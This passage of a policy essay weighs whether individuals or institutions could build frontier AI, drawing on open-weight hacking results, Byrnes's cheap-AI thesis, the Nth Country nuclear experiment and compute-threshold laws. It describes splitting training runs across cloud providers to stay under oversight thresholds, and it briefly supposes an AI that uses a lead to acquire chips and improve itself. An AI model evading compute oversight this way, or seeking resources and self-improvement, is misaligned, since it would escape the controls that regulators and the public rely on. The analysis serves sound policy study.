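For many harmful purposes, a model only has to be good enough, and being the best adds little. Fogelson and colleagues give as examples reproducing a known software flaw, automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through part of making a weapon. A model that can do one of these does not lose the ability when a better model appears. Other harms, such as attacking many targets at once or outmanoeuvring an active defender, depend more on having an advantage.

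Defenders with access to the leading closed models have a head start. AISI found that GLM-5.2, then the most capable open-weight model at hacking, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months, so defenders' head start has been shrinking. The simulated network had no security staff defending it, so the results are a poor guide to attacks on well-guarded targets.

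Defenders can use those months to find flaws before attackers do, but users also have to install the fixes. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported an experiment in which GLM-5.3, a later open-weight model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each. This didn't require a stronger closed model that might have found the original flaws itself.

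How much the head start helps also depends on who has it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. A software company with access to the strongest models may get a great deal done in four months, but a hospital has to wait for its suppliers to send patches and then install them when it can spare the computers.

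## Does the record carry over to AI? The arguments premise by premise

The history of outsiders in dual-use technology supports two opposite predictions about who could build a frontier model. The argument from ideas favours the individual:

1. Individuals kept up with institutions in fields where the main obstacle was a lack of ideas.
2. Progress in AI may come to depend mainly on ideas.
3. AI agents can do the work of the staff that an individual cannot afford.
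4. An individual could therefore reach the frontier.

The argument from capital favours the institution:

1. Individuals did not keep up in fields where the main obstacle was the cost of equipment or materials.
2. Frontier AI depends mainly on compute, which is expensive.
3. Institutions hire or copy outsiders who discover something useful.
4. An individual will therefore not reach the frontier.

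Both historical premises could be true, since they concern different fields. The arguments conflict over whether ideas or compute limits progress in AI, and the answer could change over time.

### How well the history supports each argument

The known cases support the argument from ideas less well than its first premise suggests. A lack of ideas was the main obstacle in six of the 31 cases scored earlier, and in four of those six the outsiders were paid university researchers. The other two are Ralph Merkle and José Luis Delgado. Merkle was about four years behind GCHQ, which is impressive for a student but isn't keeping up, and Delgado found a weakness in one signature scheme.

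The historical record gives more support to the argument from capital. The Wrights, Robert Goddard and the Berlin rocket club all led for a while, though, when their fields were young and did not yet need much money. LLMs are long past that stage, but a different kind of AI could return the field to it.

### Byrnes's case for a much cheaper kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, expects this to happen. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that LLMs will never be able to carry out projects such as founding and running a large company without human help. He thinks somebody will eventually find another method that can, and that it will resemble how the human brain learns.

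Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, has a fairly uniform structure and learns most of what it knows after birth. The instructions for building a brain fit into a rather small genome, and people with essentially the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex learns, so Byrnes concludes that at least one powerful and fairly simple learning method remains undiscovered.

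Byrnes guesses that training such an AI to human level would take something like one gaming graphics card, or a thousandth of the compute used for the LLMs of 2022. GPT-4, which he uses for comparison, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A thousandth of that, 2 × 10^22 FLOP, would cost about $13,000 at the price per FLOP that Hugo Vergnes paid for his home-made model.

Byrnes also thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, it would take only 0 to 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at nearly everything. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on LLMs, assumes millions of person-years for the same step. He guesses all this might happen in 5 to 25 years.

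If he is right, compute would no longer keep individuals out. But his account doesn't particularly favour a lone amateur as the discoverer. The 30 person-years start only when the method looks promising, and he thinks most of the work comes before then. Researchers have already spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex. His account gives more support to a very short lag. He estimates that once the method is known and developed, tens of thousands of people or groups worldwide could train a superintelligence from scratch, whoever found the method first.

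In the longest reply beneath the essay, a commenter accepts that a new method may appear but argues that it would not arrive nearly complete. The first version would be weak and inefficient, perhaps combined with an LLM, and a laboratory with a huge data centre could make it useful by running it at great scale. The commenter expects this to happen more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, and thinks the large system could by then be automating much of AI research. LLMs also have a simple core, which the commenter thinks would fit in a 30-page guide, yet they took many years to develop.

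Byrnes answers that LLMs would already be better at anything a partial version could do, so hardly anyone would invest in it. Another commenter doubts this because evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful. On this view, if the brain depends on, say, 20 innovations, an AI with only some of them should still be worth having. A third points out that an engineer copying a modern steam engine piece by piece might have nothing that works until the last piece is in place, even though the engine's inventors improved it gradually.

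The most important question in this dispute is probably whether a partial version would be useful. The large laboratories would have time to notice a useful one and outspend its inventor, but a small group could finish the work in obscurity if only the complete version were useful. Experience with AI so far favours the critics, since LLMs and Go programs both improved over years and attracted money as they improved. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. His examples of inventions that could have come much earlier include Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases.

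Another of his comparisons is out of date. He gave the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, as an example of something people had failed to solve despite large rewards, but mathematicians proved it with the help of AI in November 2026. The proof is some evidence against his prediction that LLMs will contribute to the search for a new kind of AI only as ordinary research tools, such as search engines, do. If AI agents can find the missing ideas themselves, the laboratories with the most agents have the best chance of finding them first.

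Falling compute prices help his case, though. One commenter estimates that 3 × 10^23 FLOP, very roughly what a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and will cost around $30,000 by 2030. Many more people will then be able to afford experiments of that size. The commenter still gave only about a 20% chance of human-level AI within a decade if LLM progress stalled.

### A bomb design without a bomb

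The Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s separated ideas from materials more cleanly than anything in the history of AI. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons, ran the experiment to find out whether a country with limited resources could design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025) describes the laboratory's method.

In spring 1964, Livermore gave the task to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read only unclassified publications, and could ask for computing and technical help that revealed no secrets. They communicated only in writing with the committee overseeing them, so that nobody could give them a hint by looking surprised.

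They finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory held a "hypothetical test" the next April. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told them the device would have exploded with a force similar to the Hiroshima bomb's. It was too big for a missile but would have fitted on a lorry.

The three were not amateurs, although Selden called the experiment "truly a do-it-yourself project". They had security clearances, salaries and the use of Livermore's library and computers. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The three also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos had not known. Nobody built the device, so the experiment didn't test the practical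 skills needed to make one.

They lacked plutonium. The experiment's estimate was about $60 million for a reactor and the necessary processing plants, or roughly $600 million in today's money, with several hundred staff and running costs of some $10 million a year. Access to such material is still the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive. Keeping the ideas secret had delayed three capable people by about three years, but the lack of material would have stopped them.

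### How far compute resembles plutonium

AI resembles the nuclear case in several ways, but compute is much easier to get than plutonium. Much of what an AI developer needs to know is public, and the $600 million is in the same range as the cost of a leading model. Compute also comes from a small number of suppliers, and governments restrict exports of the best chips.

| | Plutonium | Compute |
|---|---|---|
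| Can a private person legally get enough to be useful? | No | Yes, by the hour |
| Does the price of a given result fall quickly? | No | Yes, perhaps 4.5-fold a year |
| What does having too little mean? | No bomb | A weaker model |
| Can other people copy the finished product? | No | Yes, if they obtain its weights |

People who rent chips instead of buying them still have to pay for the time they use. At $2 an hour per chip, $1,000 would rent 100,000 chips for 18 seconds. Epoch AI notes that Chinese laboratories can rent chips through the cloud or smuggle them, but still expects them to struggle to close a tenfold gap in compute over the next two or three years. Access to compute therefore limits who can build the best model at a given moment, much as access to plutonium limits who can build a nuclear weapon.

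The resemblance is weaker for someone who only wants a fixed level of capability, because that person can wait for the price to fall or, unlike someone who wants a bomb, download an open-weight model.

### AI agents as staff

AI agents can already supply some of the staff an individual lacks. Mirendil's lone researcher trained a large model with agents in place of a pretraining team. But institutions can buy the same help and are buying a great deal of it.

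Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, put the figure at $2,400 a day at customer prices. That is $600,000 over 250 working days, well above the roughly $350,000 that a junior research scientist at OpenAI earns. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 a day.

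An individual with $10,000 could match the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI for about four days. A wealthier outsider could do so for a year, but would still match only one researcher. A laboratory with 300 researchers who average $2,400 a day would use $720,000 of AI daily at retail prices, though its own cost is probably lower because it doesn't pay itself retail.

More spending doesn't guarantee proportionally more research. Mink reports in *OpenAI opens the books on its AI research intern* that OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every day a human worked, but an agent can run all night and produce nothing useful. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, and an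 amateur might not notice the failures.

Agents also need compute for their experiments, and a hundred agents would propose a lot of them. An individual who uses agents to make up for a lack of staff may therefore run short of compute sooner. This wouldn't matter much for a problem that needs only thought, such as a proof, but researchers developing training methods usually have to show that they work on larger models.

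The laboratories have a further advantage because they can use their best models before anybody else, so outsiders who use AI agents are usually working with weaker models. Mink suggests that early access gives the laboratories time to work out how to use each new model in research. Epoch AI expects the effect to grow over the next few years and warns that it could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same.

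### Hiring and copying

Institutions absorbed many of the best rocket amateurs, and OpenAI hired Keller Jordan after he developed Muon in public. But hiring and copying also help smaller developers. Epoch AI points out that researchers also move from rich laboratories to poorer ones, for example from OpenAI to Mistral. It also describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory succeeds and others come to believe that the problem is solvable and worth their effort.

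Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1, the model whose success it followed. A developer could therefore catch up on a known idea with perhaps a tenth of the original compute. DeepSeek also developed and published training methods of its own, which richer laboratories could then use.

The argument from capital holds only if institutions learn of an outsider's discovery before the outsider can exploit it. They usually would, since most researchers want credit, colleagues or a job. An inventor who tells nobody also misses the kind of criticism that exposed the flaws in Phil Zimmermann's first cipher. But someone who did keep a discovery secret could hold a lead until someone else made it.

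How much a temporary lead matters depends on what it makes possible. Jordan's lead in training methods threatened nobody. In Byrnes's scenario, an AI that got ahead might use its abilities to acquire more chips and improve itself, so a lead of a few months could be decisive. The history of institutions catching up with inventors would then offer little reassurance, because catching up has usually taken years.

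### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

No individual has ever used a technology to devastate a civilisation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks this mainly shows that we have been lucky, rather than that no one ever will. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he imagines that making a nuclear explosion had turned out to need only glass, metal and a battery.

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of the bomb, and he later tried to persuade colleagues not to publish related work. In Bostrom's alternative history, this is harder because few colleagues will listen unless Szilard explains the danger, and explaining it spreads the secret. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, the American government might close every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. After the first cities were destroyed,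 governments might confiscate glass and batteries and search people's homes.

Bostrom assumes only that in a large enough population, a few people will want to cause mass destruction, out of hatred, delusion or even curiosity. Whether they can devastate a civilisation depends on how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. He thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make a bulky bomb of a few kilotons. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, he thinks civilisation would probably not last more than a few years without extraordinary policing.

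Bostrom's thought experiment shows that such a technology is conceivable but not that it is likely, and he treats its existence as an open question. It also shows that a clean record proves little. If each major new technology had a 1% chance of being this dangerous, to use an invented number, there would still be a 37% chance of getting through 100 of them without a disaster (0.99^100).

The reason for the clean record matters more than its length. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are hard to make, which kept individuals from building nuclear weapons. That is a fact about nuclear physics and gives no assurance about the next technology. If Byrnes is right about compute, the hardware for superintelligence would be as ordinary as a gaming card, like the glass and battery in Bostrom's hypothetical bomb. Byrnes also faces something like Szilard's dilemma. He expects progress to become even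 faster if word gets out about how the new kind of AI works, and the person who wrote the longest reply wondered whether Byrnes was holding back some of his reasons for fear of spreading them.

### Laws with a size threshold

Current laws mostly rest on the argument from capital, which holds that only rich companies can build frontier models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If the argument is right, these rules apply to the developers that pose the risk and spare students and small businesses the paperwork.

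Revenue is an imperfect measure of wealth, though, because a laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors before it sells anything. The threshold could therefore miss a frontier developer, even if no individual ever comes close to it.

A threshold based on compute avoids that problem. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. But better methods weaken such a threshold every year. Magic's $4 million model, which beat every open base model the company tested, probably took about a fifth of the threshold amount. The AI that Byrnes imagines would take 2 × 10^22 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the threshold. European officials can also designate smaller models, but they would first have to know that those models existed.

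If the argument from ideas is right, these laws might not cover the first person to build the most dangerous model in the world, or the many who copied it. That person would have no duty under the RAISE Act to publish a safety plan or report an accident. Lowering the threshold to 2 × 10^22 FLOP would extend the law to anyone with about $13,000 to spend on training, including many people doing nothing dangerous. Byrnes thinks knowing where the giant data centres are would help governments only slightly. He considers restrictions on small experiments and published papers too unlikely to be worth much discussion, and cites America's failed attempt to control the export of encryption.

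Monitoring could do more about people who use a lot of compute but hide it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes "compute structuring", in which a developer divides one training run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a small job. Twenty companies could each supply 5 × 10^24 FLOP towards a run of 10^26, and none would see a job above the European threshold.

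Cloud companies might detect this by checking their customers' identities and looking at how much data the rented computers exchange, and with which addresses. They would have to share that information with each other, which they currently have little reason to do. A careful developer could also make detection harder by having the computers communicate less often or at irregular times. Kryś and colleagues think features built into the chips could help, but describe work on all these methods as preliminary.

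Monitoring of this kind would strengthen a law based on the argument from capital. At the price Vergnes paid, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $67 million however many companies shared it, so the people the monitoring caught would be rich. It would not find someone training a model on ten chips, because that job would look ordinary.

Volunteer networks are harder to deal with than divided cloud jobs. Kryś and colleagues warn that a network whose computers coordinate directly with one another might have no off switch and no operator whom a government could order to stop. No training network was fully decentralised when they wrote. They also see benefits in such networks, including training on private data that never leaves its owner's computer and a check on the power of the largest companies. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind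 the frontier while defences improve.
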